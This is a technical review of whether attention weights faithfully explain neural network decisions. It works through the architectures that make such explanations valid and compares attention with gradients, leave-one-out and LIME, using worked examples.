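# Explaining neural network decisions from attention weights, and the architectures this requires

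## Attention layers and the explanations read from them

Neural networks that process text or images work on a sequence of parts, either the tokens of a sentence (words or pieces of words) or the patches of a picture. An attention layer gives each part a number, its attention weight, and uses the weights to average the parts into one vector. The weights are never negative and sum to 1, so they can be read as shares. If a network labels a film review negative and the word "waste" has the largest share, a reader might conclude that "waste" is the reason for the label.

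Researchers have often used attention weights to explain a network's output in image captioning, the analysis of hospital records and many other tasks. Since 2019, they have disputed whether the weights explain anything. Much of the answer depends on the design of the rest of the network, so this section first describes how attention layers work.

### How the layer computes its weights

The encoder comes before the attention layer and turns each token or patch into a vector. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) used one to translate English into French. Earlier translation networks had compressed the whole source sentence into a single fixed-length vector, and their output got worse as sentences grew longer. Bahdanau and colleagues instead kept one vector per word. Two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item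 at a time and carry a running state, went through the sentence in opposite directions, and each word's vector joined their two states at that position. Each vector therefore holds information about the whole sentence, especially its own word and the words nearby.

The attention layer compares the encoded vectors with a query. The terms now in use come from *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017). A query is a vector that represents what the network is currently computing, such as the next French word. Each input position has a key, which the layer compares with the query, and a value vector, which goes into the average. In the 2014 translator, a single encoder vector served as both key and value. A classifier has no next word to produce, so its query is either the encoded question, in a network that answers questions, or a vector learned in training.

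The comparison yields a score, and there are two common ways to compute it. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, set them side by side. For a query q and a key k, additive attention computes

score(q, k) = wᵀ tanh(W₁k + W₂q)

where training sets the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the vector w. This is a small neural network with one hidden layer. Scaled dot-product attention is simpler:

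score(q, k) = q·k / √d

where d is the length of the key. Multiply the matching entries of the two vectors, add up the products, divide by √d.

A function called softmax then turns the scores s₁ to sₙ into weights, and the layer sums the value vectors v₁ to vₙ accordingly:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

output = α₁v₁ + … + αₙvₙ

If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each exponential by that total gives weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

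This small example shows three properties of attention weights that are easy to forget when reading a heat map. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so scores of 102, 101 and 100 would give exactly the same weights as 2, 1 and 0. A token's weight also depends on the other tokens' scores. Adding a fourth token with a score of 2 lowers the first token's weight from 0.665 to 0.399, although the first token's score is unchanged. Finally, the weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the input is relevant to the query.

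Vaswani and colleagues divide by √d because vectors with many entries tend to produce large scores. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d. The keys in their model had 64 entries, so √d was 8. Without the division, the scores in the example would be 16, 8 and 0, and the first token would get 0.9997 of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that scores this extreme leave softmax with tiny gradients, which slow learning. The choice between the two scoring functions seems to matter little for explanation, though, since Jain and Wallace ran their experiments with both and got broadly comparable results.

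### One attention layer on top, or attention throughout

The simplest design puts a single attention layer above an encoder. The networks that Jain and Wallace studied for text classification have this form, called an attention-pooling classifier. The encoder produces vectors h₁ to hₙ, attention averages them into one vector, and an output layer predicts the class from that vector. For a review of 100 words, attention produces 100 weights, one per word. People understandably read these weights as reasons for the prediction, because nothing reaches the output layer except through the weighted sum.

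The transformer architecture that Vaswani and colleagues introduced has attention inside the encoder itself. Bibal, Cardon and colleagues (2022) note in *Is Attention Explanation?*, an overview of the dispute, that BERT, a transformer for text, contains attention layers by design, while researchers generally add one on top of a recurrent network. The transformer's encoder uses self-attention, in which queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence. Each position has its own query and takes its own weighted average over the whole sequence, so ten tokens give ten sets of ten weights, or 100 numbers.

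An attention head is one attention operation, and a transformer layer runs several in parallel. Each head has its own learned matrices for producing queries, keys and values, so different heads can weight the same sentence quite differently (*Machine Learning*, 2025). The layer joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by another learned matrix. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position's vector separately. The 2017 base model had eight heads per layer and six layers in its encoder, each taking the previous layer's output as its input. For a ten-token sentence, each head produces 10 × 10 = 100 attention weights, so the encoder produces 8 × 6 × 100 = 4,800. An explanation that shows one weight per token uses only ten of these, and there is no obvious rule for choosing which ten.

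Skip connections further complicate explanations based on attention weights. The transformer adds the input of each attention operation and each feed-forward network to its output, giving x + Sublayer(x), and then rescales the sum. A position's earlier contents therefore reach later layers by a path that no attention weight measures. An attention-pooling classifier has no such path around its single layer.

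Vaswani and colleagues suggested that self-attention might have the "side benefit" of making models more interpretable. They had looked at the weights of individual heads and found that many heads seemed to follow the syntax or meaning of the sentence.

### From weights to heat maps

A heat map of attention weights is easy to make for text, by shading each word in proportion to its weight. Bahdanau and colleagues drew a grid with the English words along one side and the French words along the other, and colored each cell from black (0) to white (1). Most of the bright cells lay on the diagonal, but they left it where French reverses the English word order. For "European Economic Area", the network put its weight on "Area" when it produced "zone", then on "Economic", then on "European". The weights for "l'" in "l'homme" fell on both "the" and "man", which makes sense because the form of the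 French article depends on the noun.

*Show, Attend and Tell* (Xu, Ba and colleagues, 2015) applied the method to image captions. Its encoder turned a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of vectors, and the attention layer gave each of the 196 cells a weight for each word of the caption. To draw the weights as a map, Xu and colleagues enlarged the grid by a factor of 16 and blurred it. The bright patches often covered the object that the word named, and when a caption contained a mistake, they gave some idea of how it came about. Xu and colleagues described this as an extra layer of interpretability. They also noted that the image regions feeding neighboring cells overlap heavily, so a bright patch is much less precise than it looks.

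Researchers next applied attention to medicine, where more depends on an explanation. In *RETAIN*, Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) built a model for health records with two levels of attention, meant to pick out influential past visits and then the important entries within them. They tested it on 14 million visits by 263,000 patients and reported that it was about as easy to interpret as traditional models. In *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018) trained a network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries. Each code had its own learned query, and therefore its own weights over the text. The passage with the highest weight served as the explanation for that code.

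Translation grids showed alignments, which anyone who knows both languages can check, but later heat maps, such as those over discharge summaries, were supposed to show the reasons for a model's decisions. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) called attention an important way to explain neural models, "at least for tasks with an alignment modeled between inputs and outputs". Three years later, Jain and Wallace quoted the sentence as the common view in the field but left out the qualification.

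### Plausible and faithful explanations

Mullenbach and colleagues had a physician evaluate their explanations. For each of 100 predicted codes, he marked which of several short snippets adequately explained the code, without knowing which method had produced which snippet. He marked the attention snippet as informative for 46 codes and as highly informative for 22. Another method ignored the network and picked the passage whose wording best matched the official description of the code. He marked its snippet as informative for 48 codes and as highly informative for 20, though the study left out cases in which this method found no match, which makes its results look somewhat better. A physician can evidently find a snippet informative even when it has no connection to what the network computed.

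An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it describes what the model actually used. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate the two, and that this is dangerous. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but unfaithful explanation. This may be the worst case, because the judge will mistake the explanation for the model's reasoning.

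Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, even though the highlights would always be false as explanations. Neither human ratings nor better human performance can therefore establish that an explanation is faithful, and Jacovi and Goldberg want tests of faithfulness to exclude both. They apply the same standard to models reputed to be interpretable by design, such as those with attention, and argue that this interpretability still has to be checked.

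They doubt that any explanation will be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will diverge from it somewhere. They ask for a measure of how faithful an explanation is, which could be high for one model or task and low for another.

### Gradients, leave-one-out and erasure

A heat map marks some inputs as mattering more to the decision than others. Researchers can test this without relying on people's opinions by changing the inputs and seeing how the decision changes.

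The gentlest interference is mathematical. An input gradient is the derivative of a class's score with respect to an input, and it measures how fast the score changes when that input changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) used gradients to map which areas of an image bear on a class. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015) did the same for text, where the input is a word's embedding, the vector that stands for the word on entry to the network. Near a given input e, the score is roughly a linear function,

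S(e) ≈ wᵀe + b

where w is the derivative, and large entries in w mark a sensitive word. The meaning of the number is clear, as DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, observe, although the results can be counterintuitive. It is also strictly local. The effect of a tiny nudge to "waste" need not match the effect of deleting it.

Leave-one-out measures the effect of deleting an input directly, by removing it, running the model again and recording the change in output. If a model gives "negative" a probability of 0.99 with the word "waste" and 0.80 without it, the word's importance is 0.19. Li and colleagues used a version of this on sentiment classifiers, measuring importance as the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. The word "greatest" had an importance of 9.46 in a bidirectional LSTM (a recurrent network with gates that control what it retains) and 0.74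 in a plain recurrent network trained on the same data. A word's importance in this sense depends on the model, so knowing the language is not enough to predict it. Some words had negative importance, meaning the model did better without them.

Leave-one-out can miss the importance of redundant words. If a review says "awful" twice, deleting either one may change nothing, which makes both look unimportant. The effect of deleting one depends on whether the other is still there, but explaining a decision with a heat map relies on the assumption that different parts of the input contribute independently of each other. Jacovi and Goldberg list this assumption without endorsing it.

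An erasure test removes the items an explanation ranks highest, often several at once, and checks how soon the decision changes. If the ranking is faithful, the decision should change early. DeYoung and colleagues turn this test into a score called comprehensiveness, which measures the drop in the predicted probability when the highlighted words are removed. For a second score, sufficiency, they run the model on the highlighted words alone.

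*Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019) describes a test that leaves the text intact, sets the largest attention weight to zero, and rescales the rest so that they sum to 1 again. In the example above, the weights 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 would become 0, 0.731 and 0.269. The paper compares the effect with that of zeroing another weight chosen at random. Zeroing a weight can give a different result from deleting the word, because the encoder has already processed the word before its weight is zeroed, and traces of it may remain in the vectors of its neighbors.

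Leave-one-out is model-agnostic, meaning that it works on any model that someone can run, using only the inputs and outputs. Gradients are not model-agnostic, because they require a differentiable model and access to its internals. The two best-known general tools are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which runs the model on many altered copies of one input and fits a simple, readable model to the results. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which gives each feature an importance value for one prediction by estimating its Shapley value, a game-theoretic way to divide a joint payoff among players. Kernel SHAP is the model-agnostic version; *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) also describes a version that works only on tree-based models.

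Attention weights exist only in networks with an attention layer, and what they refer to depends on what lies below and above that layer. The two questions are therefore which models allow the weights to be read as an explanation of a decision, and whether the explanation is true for those models.

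## How a classifier must be built for its weights to serve as an explanation

In an attention-pooling classifier, a little algebra gives the exact amount that each encoded input adds to the decision. In the version that Jain and Wallace studied, the output layer multiplies the pooled vector

c = α₁h₁ + … + αₙhₙ

by a learned vector θ. The result, θ·c, is the class score, which a final function turns into a probability. Multiplication by θ is linear, so multiplying each input first and averaging afterwards gives the same result:

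class score = α₁(θ·h₁) + … + αₙ(θ·hₙ)

The contribution of input t is therefore αₜ(θ·hₜ). The second factor, θ·hₜ, is the class score the network would give if all the attention were on input t. A heat map of attention weights shows only the first factor, αₜ.

Suppose the three tokens from the earlier example, with weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, have individual class scores of 0.1, 3 and −2.

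| Token | Attention weight | Own class score | Contribution | Change in class score when its weight becomes 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.665 | 0.1 | 0.07 | +1.03 |
| Second | 0.245 | 3 | 0.73 | −0.77 |
| Third | 0.090 | −2 | −0.18 | +0.26 |

The contributions add up to a class score of 0.62. The first token has two-thirds of the attention but contributes least in absolute size, because its own score is close to zero. The second has a quarter of the attention but contributes more than the total. The third token's contribution is negative, which its attention weight cannot show because attention weights are never negative.

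The last column applies the test from *Is Attention Interpretable?*, which sets one weight to zero and rescales the others. By this measure the first token matters most after all, as the heat map suggests, but in an unexpected direction. Without it the class score would be higher, since most of its attention would go to the second token, while someone looking at the heat map would take it for the main reason in favor of the class. If S is the original class score, zeroing the weight of token t changes it by

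−αₜ(θ·hₜ − S) / (1 − αₜ)

A token's contribution measures its effect relative to having nothing in its place, while the zeroing test measures its effect relative to the tokens that would replace it. Both comparisons are legitimate, but they can give different results even in a network this simple, so an explanation should specify which one it uses.

### Five conditions

A reader can rank the inputs by their contribution to the decision from the attention weights alone if the network meets five conditions. Most popular designs fail to meet at least one of them.

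Each input feature must have exactly one weight. Multi-head attention breaks this condition because each head gives a token a different weight, and so does any layer that weights bundles of features. In the health records that Choi and colleagues used for RETAIN, a visit has three medical codes on average and as many as 62, so a doctor can't tell from a large weight on a visit which code was responsible. Multiple classes cause a similar problem. A network that sorts questions into ten topics has ten vectors θ, and so ten contributions for every word, but a single attention layer gives the word only one weight. The network that Mullenbach and colleagues trained on discharge summaries avoids this by having separate weights for each diagnosis or procedure code.

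The vector hₜ must depend only on input t. Otherwise, αₜ weights a vector that may hold evidence from anywhere in the text. Self-attention breaks this condition, and so do recurrent encoders, which can spread the evidence from a few words across many positions. For comparison, Jain and Wallace also built a classifier that meets the condition. It computes each hₜ from that word's embedding alone, using a linear projection and a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

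Networks for pathology often meet this condition too. A scan of a tissue slide can have billions of pixels, so software cuts it into patches, and the network has to learn from one label for the whole slide. Researchers call this multiple instance learning. *CAR-MIL* (Chraki, Marza and colleagues, 2026) builds on the standard design, in which the encoder processes every patch separately before attention pools them.

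No route to the output layer may bypass the weighted sum. The skip connections in transformers break this condition.

The output layer must be linear. Many classifiers put a hidden layer with a ReLU or a similar function between the pooled vector and the class scores, which makes the algebra above fail. Suppose a hidden unit outputs the amount by which its input exceeds 1, and otherwise outputs 0. Two patches that add 0.8 and 0.7 to its input produce 0.5 together and nothing separately, so there is no obvious way to divide the 0.5 between them. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) points out that, because of such functions, patches with low attention can still contribute substantially to a prediction.

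Additive MIL, a design by Javed and colleagues, restores an exact sum by changing the order of operations. According to *Finding Regions of Interest in Whole Slide Images Using Multiple Instance Learning* (2024), it multiplies each patch's vector by its attention weight, passes the result through a small classifier that scores each class, and only then adds up the scores. The classifier need not be linear, because it processes each patch separately. However, the explanation then consists of the patch scores instead of the attention weights.

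Finally, the inputs' own class scores must have the same sign and be similar in size. Whether they do depends more on training than on design. Sentiment classifiers will often fail this condition because reviews mix praise with complaints. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (2018), which proposed pooling patches by attention, described the weights fairly cautiously as a "proxy" for the scores of individual patches. *Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) replaces the proxy with a signed score that combines a patch's attention with its own prediction. The score uses attention before normalization so that patches from slides of different sizes can be compared.

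An experiment by Chraki and colleagues shows how much the sign can matter. They made bags of handwritten digits and labeled a bag 1 if it contained an 8, 2 if it contained a 9, 3 if it contained both and 0 otherwise, so they knew which digits supported the label and which counted against it. They trained Additive MIL on the bags and compared both its attention weights and its patch scores with this known evidence, on a scale where 100 is perfect. Averaged over supporting and opposing digits, the attention weights got 53.4 and the patch scores 76.8. On supporting digits alone, the weights did slightly better, with 82.1 against 76.4, but results varied so much over ten training runs that this difference means little. The test is somewhat harsh on attention because it counted a low weight as evidence against the label, when it might only mean that the digit was irrelevant.

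Requiring identical class scores would prevent the weights from affecting the decision. If all the inputs had exactly the same score, the weights would rank the contributions perfectly, but the class score would equal that shared score whatever the weights were, because they sum to 1. For the weights to affect the decision, the inputs' own scores must differ. The weights can then rank two contributions correctly only if the ratio between the weights exceeds any opposite ratio between the scores.

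### The hierarchical attention network

*Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2016) presents a network that builds a vector for each sentence and then combines the sentence vectors into a document vector. Each word starts as an embedding of 200 numbers. A bidirectional GRU, another gated recurrent network, processes one sentence at a time and turns each embedding into an encoded vector of 100 numbers, 50 for each direction. An additive attention layer with a learned query then weights the encoded vectors in the sentence, and their weighted sum is the sentence vector.

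The model then repeats this procedure at the sentence level. A second bidirectional GRU processes the sentence vectors in order, a second attention layer weights the encoded sentences using its own learned query, and their weighted sum is the document vector. A linear layer and a softmax turn that vector into class probabilities.

The upper half of Yang and colleagues' network is an attention-pooling classifier with a linear output layer, so the contribution formula holds exactly for encoded sentences. It doesn't hold for words, because the second GRU gives each encoded sentence information from other sentences. Without that GRU, the document vector would be a weighted sum of encoded words, and a word's true weight would be its weight within the sentence times the sentence's weight. *Multi-Attention Multiple Instance Learning* (2021) combines two levels of attention over image patches in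 essentially this way. It multiplies the weights and treats the sum of each patch's products as the patch's importance, which still leaves out the patch's own class score.

The heat maps in Yang and colleagues' paper use another number, the word's weight times the square root of its sentence's weight. They took the square root to keep important words visible in unimportant sentences. This is reasonable for a display, but it can reverse the ranking that two words would get from multiplying the weights directly. A word with a weight of 0.5 in a sentence with a weight of 0.04 gets 0.10 on the map, and a word with a weight of 0.1 in a sentence with a weight of 0.64 gets 0.08. Direct multiplication gives 0.020 and 0.064.

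Yang and colleagues also checked whether the weights depend on context. In Yelp reviews, the weight on "good" ranged from 0 to 1. It was mostly low in one-star reviews and rose with the rating, while "bad" showed the opposite pattern. They took this as confirmation that the network captures how important a word is in its context. The attention scores depend on context because the GRU mixes neighboring words into each word's vector. Without a GRU, "good" would get the same score in every sentence, since the query and the word's embedding are fixed, and its weight would change only with the scores of the other words. But this mixing also means that the vector for "good" no longer represents that word alone, so its weight can't be attributed to the word alone.

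The learned weights improved accuracy only slightly. Yang and colleagues trained a version that gives equal weight to all words in a sentence and all sentences in a document. Across six datasets, its accuracy was 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points lower than the full network's. On the 2013 Yelp reviews, it got 67.0% right, compared with 68.2% for the full network.

*Is Attention Interpretable?* applies a deliberately lenient test to networks of this type. It checks only whether the weights in the final attention layer correctly rank the importance of the vectors that enter that layer, not how those vectors relate to the original words.

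### RETAIN

In RETAIN, Choi and colleagues reversed the usual design by using recurrent networks to compute the weights and keeping the vectors that the weights multiply simple enough to trace back to the input.

A visit enters as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry for each of 615 groups of diagnoses, medications and procedures. RETAIN adds up the learned vectors of the codes recorded at visit j to get vⱼ, which depends on that visit alone. One recurrent network then goes through the visits from the latest to the earliest and produces an attention weight αⱼ for each. A second network does the same but produces a vector βⱼ, with a number between −1 and 1 for each entry of vⱼ. RETAIN multiplies βⱼ and vⱼ entry by entry, written ⊙, and sums over the visits:

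c = α₁(β₁ ⊙ v₁) + … + αₙ(βₙ ⊙ vₙ)

A linear output layer θ turns c into a score for, say, heart failure. Once α and β are known, everything between the codes and the score is multiplication and addition. The contribution of code k at visit j is therefore

αⱼ θ·(βⱼ ⊙ eₖ)

where eₖ is the learned vector for that code. If the input is a measurement instead of a zero or a one, the formula also includes its value.

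The vector β can change the sign of a contribution. Suppose a visit has an α of 0.5, a code has the vector (1, 2), and θ is (1, 1). If β is (0.8, 0.5), the code contributes 0.5 × (0.8 + 1.0) = 0.9. If β is (0.8, −0.5), it contributes 0.5 × (0.8 − 1.0) = −0.1. A visit with a large α may therefore contribute little to the prediction, because its codes' contributions may cancel each other out or be close to zero. Choi and colleagues' formula thus doesn't support their claim that the visits that contribute to a prediction are easy to find because they have the largest α.

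Choi and colleagues illustrated the formula with a patient who had skin problems for some time, then an irregular heartbeat, valve disease and coronary disease, and finally a diagnosis of heart failure. The recent heart codes contributed most to the prediction, and the skin codes contributed little. When they ran the same visits in reverse order, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 9.0%, and the heart codes, now in the distant past, contributed less. The codes and their learned vectors were the same in both runs, so the whole difference came from α and β.

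This result also shows that the contribution formula leaves out a code's indirect effects. The formula takes α and β as given, but the recurrent networks compute them from many visits at once, so a code also affects the prediction by changing the weights of other codes. In a further test, Choi and colleagues added two heart medications to the original record from day 219 onward. The medications had negative contributions, and they also reduced the positive contributions of valve disease and irregular heartbeat at the last visit. The predicted risk fell to 21.7%. A doctor who used the formula to estimate the risk without the medications would count only the medications' own contributions and miss the change in those of the other codes.

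Jain and Wallace made a similar choice in their gradient experiments, holding the attention weights fixed while measuring each word's effect. Computing each attention score from its own input alone would remove much of the indirect influence, but not all of it, because softmax makes every weight depend on all the scores. RETAIN's contributions therefore show exactly how the score for one prediction breaks down, but are less reliable for predicting what would happen if the record were different. They are still far more informative than the visit weights alone, and RETAIN was about as accurate as an ordinary recurrent network on the heart failure task.

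### Attention, gradients and LIME on one network

In *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) worked out the explanations that different methods give for a network simple enough to analyze. The network classifies film reviews as positive or negative and has a single attention layer with several heads. A matrix maps each token's embedding, combined with a vector for its position, to a value vector vₜ, so vₜ contains nothing from other tokens. The query comes from a special token that the network uses for classification. Each head has its own attention weights, value vectors and part θ of a linear output layer, and the class score is the average over the heads.

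A token's contribution in this network is αₜ(θ·vₜ) averaged over the heads. The design does not give each token a single weight or ensure that the tokens' own class scores are similar, but it meets the other three conditions.

To make a heat map, people have to merge the weights from all the heads into one number per token, usually by taking the average or the maximum. This choice can change the ranking. If two heads give one token weights of 0.6 and 0, and another token 0.35 and 0.35, the first has the higher maximum and the second has the higher average. Neither the average nor the maximum includes θ or vₜ, and neither can be negative. For one review, all the methods that Lopardo and colleagues compared marked "questionable" as highly significant, but only the two attention methods ranked "popular" above every other word.

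The gradient contains more information. For one head, Lopardo and colleagues show that the gradient of the class score with respect to a token's embedding is

αₜ Wᵥᵀθ + (αₜ / √d)(θ·vₜ − S) Wₖᵀq

where Wᵥ and Wₖ are the matrices that produce the value vectors and keys, q is the query, d is the length of the keys and S is the head's class score. The part before the plus sign is the effect of changing the token's value vector while its weight stays fixed. The rest is the effect of changing the attention weights, which is the kind of indirect influence that RETAIN's formula leaves out. It contains the difference θ·vₜ − S, which also appeared in the zeroing test. In the example with three tokens, the first token's own score of 0.1 is below the class score of 0.62, so a change to its key that draws more attention to it lowers the class score.

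Both parts of the gradient contain αₜ. Lopardo and colleagues think this may explain some of the correlation between gradients and attention weights, but they caution that the same may not hold for deeper networks.

For text, LIME makes its altered copies by replacing random sets of words with a placeholder for unknown words, and the simple model that it fits is linear. For long documents in which no word repeats, Lopardo and colleagues show that a word's coefficient in one head is approximately

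1.5 × (αₜ(θ·vₜ) − α′ₜ(θ·v′ₜ))

where v′ₜ is the placeholder's value vector at the same position, and α′ₜ is the weight it would get there if placeholders filled the whole text. In other words, LIME reports about one and a half times the difference between the word's contribution and the placeholder's. The formula matched the output of the LIME software well, even for documents of a few dozen tokens. If θ·vₜ is zero, the word's attention weight drops out of the result, as it should, because the output layer cancels its effect. But a word whose contribution happens to be close to the placeholder's gets a coefficient near zero, so the explanation partly depends on which placeholder LIME uses.

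Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME offer more useful insights than attention weights. For this network the argument is convincing, since both methods take the output layer into account and the weights do not. The argument is weaker for LIME, because anyone with access to the network could compute αₜ(θ·vₜ) directly, without deleting any words. LIME is more useful for networks where no such formula exists, but the analysis barely covers those yet. The network it studies has one layer, no skip connections and no non-linear functions besides softmax. Lopardo and colleagues expect skip connections to be easy to include because they are linear, but they leave multiple layers and additional non-linear functions, both of which most transformers have, to future work.

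## How the encoder below the attention layer spreads information between inputs

One of Jain and Wallace's examples is a film review that contains the words "what a waste of time". Their classifier labels it negative, and "waste" stands out on the heat map. But the encoder below the attention layer is a bidirectional LSTM, so the vector at the position of "waste" also depends on every other word in the review, an effect called context mixing. The attention weight therefore describes the position, and describes the word only to the extent that the encoder has kept the word's information there.

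### Context mixing in recurrent and convolutional encoders

In a bidirectional LSTM, each word's vector joins a forward and a backward state. A simplified version without the gates shows how this affects a heat map. Suppose each word has one number, its evidence for the label "negative", and each state is the current word's number plus half the previous state in the same direction. In "what a waste of time", suppose "waste" has the number 2 and the other words have 0. In reading order, the forward states are 0, 0, 2, 1 and 0.5, and the backward states are 0.5, 1, 2, 0 and 0. If the output layer adds the two states at each position, the class scores are 0.5, 1, 4, 1 and 0.5.

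The word "of" supplies no evidence, yet its position has a score of 1. If all the attention were on that position, the prediction would still be "negative", and the heat map would attribute it to "of". Mixing also makes a word's influence hard to remove by changing attention weights. With equal weights of 0.2, the class score is 1.4. Deleting "waste" from the text lowers the score to 0, but setting its weight to zero and rescaling the others lowers it only to 0.75, because the neighboring vectors still hold half or a quarter of the evidence.

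A real LSTM learns what information to carry along and how far. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) suggests that the training objective is part of the problem. It rewards only labeling the whole text correctly, so training does little to keep a word's information at that word's own position.

Translation networks may keep more of each input word's information at its own position, since they have to produce every word of the output. *Interrogating the Explanatory Power of Attention in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) found that the encoder's last state in an attention-based translator was a poor summary of the sentence and mostly held context from the end of it. The paper suggests this may be because training with attention distributes the information among the states so that the network can select the relevant parts.

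A convolutional encoder computes each vector from a fixed window of nearby words, which limits how far information can travel, although stacking layers widens the window. But even short distances matter. *A Convolutional Encoder Model for Neural Machine Translation* (2016) plotted attention grids for convolutional and bidirectional LSTM encoders. In some convolutional models the highest weights were consistently one token off, while the weights above the LSTM were sharper but did not always mark the correct source word. Anyone who knows both languages can spot such a shift in a translation grid, but readers have no comparable way to check a heat map for a sentiment label.

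In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) measured how closely encoded vectors correspond to the words at their positions. According to the survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), they used gradients to estimate how much each input word influences a given vector, then computed the entropy of those influences. An entropy of zero means that a single word determines the vector. On three text classification tasks, with both LSTMs and transformers, they found only a weak relationship between a vector and the word at the same position. Sparse attention, which sets many weights to exactly zero, did not help, because the vectors at the few remaining positions can still depend on many words.

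The encoder's vectors within a text can also become similar. *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) measured their conicity, the average cosine between each vector and the mean of all the vectors, which is 1 when they all point the same way. For LSTM encoders, conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across datasets. The more similar the vectors are, the less their weighted average depends on the attention weights.

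### Comparing attention with gradients and leave-one-out

Jain and Wallace reasoned that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should roughly agree with other measures of a word's importance. They trained classifiers on seven two-class datasets, including film reviews, posts about baseball or hockey, and hospital discharge summaries. They also tested models on question answering and natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

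For each test text, Jain and Wallace ranked the words by attention weight, by the size of the gradient and by leave-one-out. They then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of words:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Identical rankings have a τ of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. If there are no ties, a τ of 0.40 means the two rankings agree on the order of 70% of pairs. At 0.08 they agree on 54%, slightly more than the 50% expected by chance.

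The table shows the average τ for some of the datasets. A range covers the averages for the different predicted classes. The averaging encoder is the simple one described earlier, which computes each vector from one word's embedding.

| Dataset | Attention and gradient, BiLSTM | Attention and gradient, averaging encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (sentences from film reviews) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
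| IMDB (full film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Diabetes (discharge summaries) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |
| CNN (questions about news articles) | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
| SNLI (natural language inference) | 0.36–0.42 | 0.53–0.59 | 0.43–0.44 |

Agreement was higher with the averaging encoder on every dataset. The correlations for the bidirectional LSTM are weak but not due to chance. On IMDB, nearly every review had a statistically significant correlation, mostly because the reviews are long enough for even a weak correlation to reach significance.

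Jain and Wallace suspected that agreement was weak because the recurrent encoder mixes context. They expected better agreement where a few words strongly indicate the answer, and thought they saw it in the diabetes summaries and in tweets about drug side effects. But the gradient results for diabetes fit this explanation poorly. The average τ was 0.38 when the model predicted diabetes, which is when such words should be present, and 0.47 when it did not.

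### Why the averaging encoder agrees with gradients

Some of the averaging encoder's high agreement follows from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradients. They took the derivative of the prediction with respect to a number xₜ that is 1 because the word is present at position t and that multiplies the word's embedding. They kept the attention weights fixed and ignored the sign of the result. With an averaging encoder, changing xₜ affects only hₜ. If the encoder's linear projection has no constant term, hₜ grows in proportion to xₜ, so the derivative of the class score S is simple:

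|∂S/∂xₜ| = αₜ |θ·hₜ|

Turning the class score into a probability multiplies all these derivatives by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. The gradient measure is thus the absolute value of the word's contribution, and the attention weight αₜ is one of its two factors. A constant term in the projection would change the other factor, but αₜ would remain a factor.

In a recurrent network, changing one word affects the vectors at all positions:

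∂S/∂xₜ = α₁ θ·(∂h₁/∂xₜ) + … + αₙ θ·(∂hₙ/∂xₜ)

The weight at the word's own position now appears in only one of n terms. If the LSTM has carried most of the word's evidence to other positions, the other terms may be larger.

Even in the simple network, attention weights and contributions can rank tokens differently despite sharing a factor. In the earlier example with three tokens, attention ranks the tokens first, second, third, but the sizes of their contributions rank them second, third, first. Only one of the three pairs has the same order in both rankings, so τ is (1 − 2)/3, or −0.33. The averages of 0.65 and above on real reviews therefore suggest that attention weights varied more from word to word than the words' own class scores did.

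Leave-one-out doesn't require fixed attention weights, so it is a useful check. Jain and Wallace report that the average τ between attention and leave-one-out was about 0.375 higher for the averaging encoder than for the bidirectional LSTM. The algebra helps explain this result. With an averaging encoder and a fixed query, deleting a word leaves the other words' vectors and attention scores unchanged. Deletion therefore has the same effect as the zeroing test, whose formula also contains αₜ. For the three tokens, the absolute changes were 1.03, 0.77 and 0.26, in the same order as the weights, so τ is 1 instead of −0.33.

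Researchers still justify attention heat maps on the grounds that a feature's attention weight scales the derivative of the output with respect to that feature. *AttentionDep* (2025), a model that grades the severity of depression from people's posts, relies on this fact. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) makes a similar argument for models that reason about images, but calls it a heuristic because the full gradient also has terms that pass through the keys and queries. The argument also requires an encoder that keeps features separate. Otherwise, the weight scales the effect of a position, which may contain information from several features.

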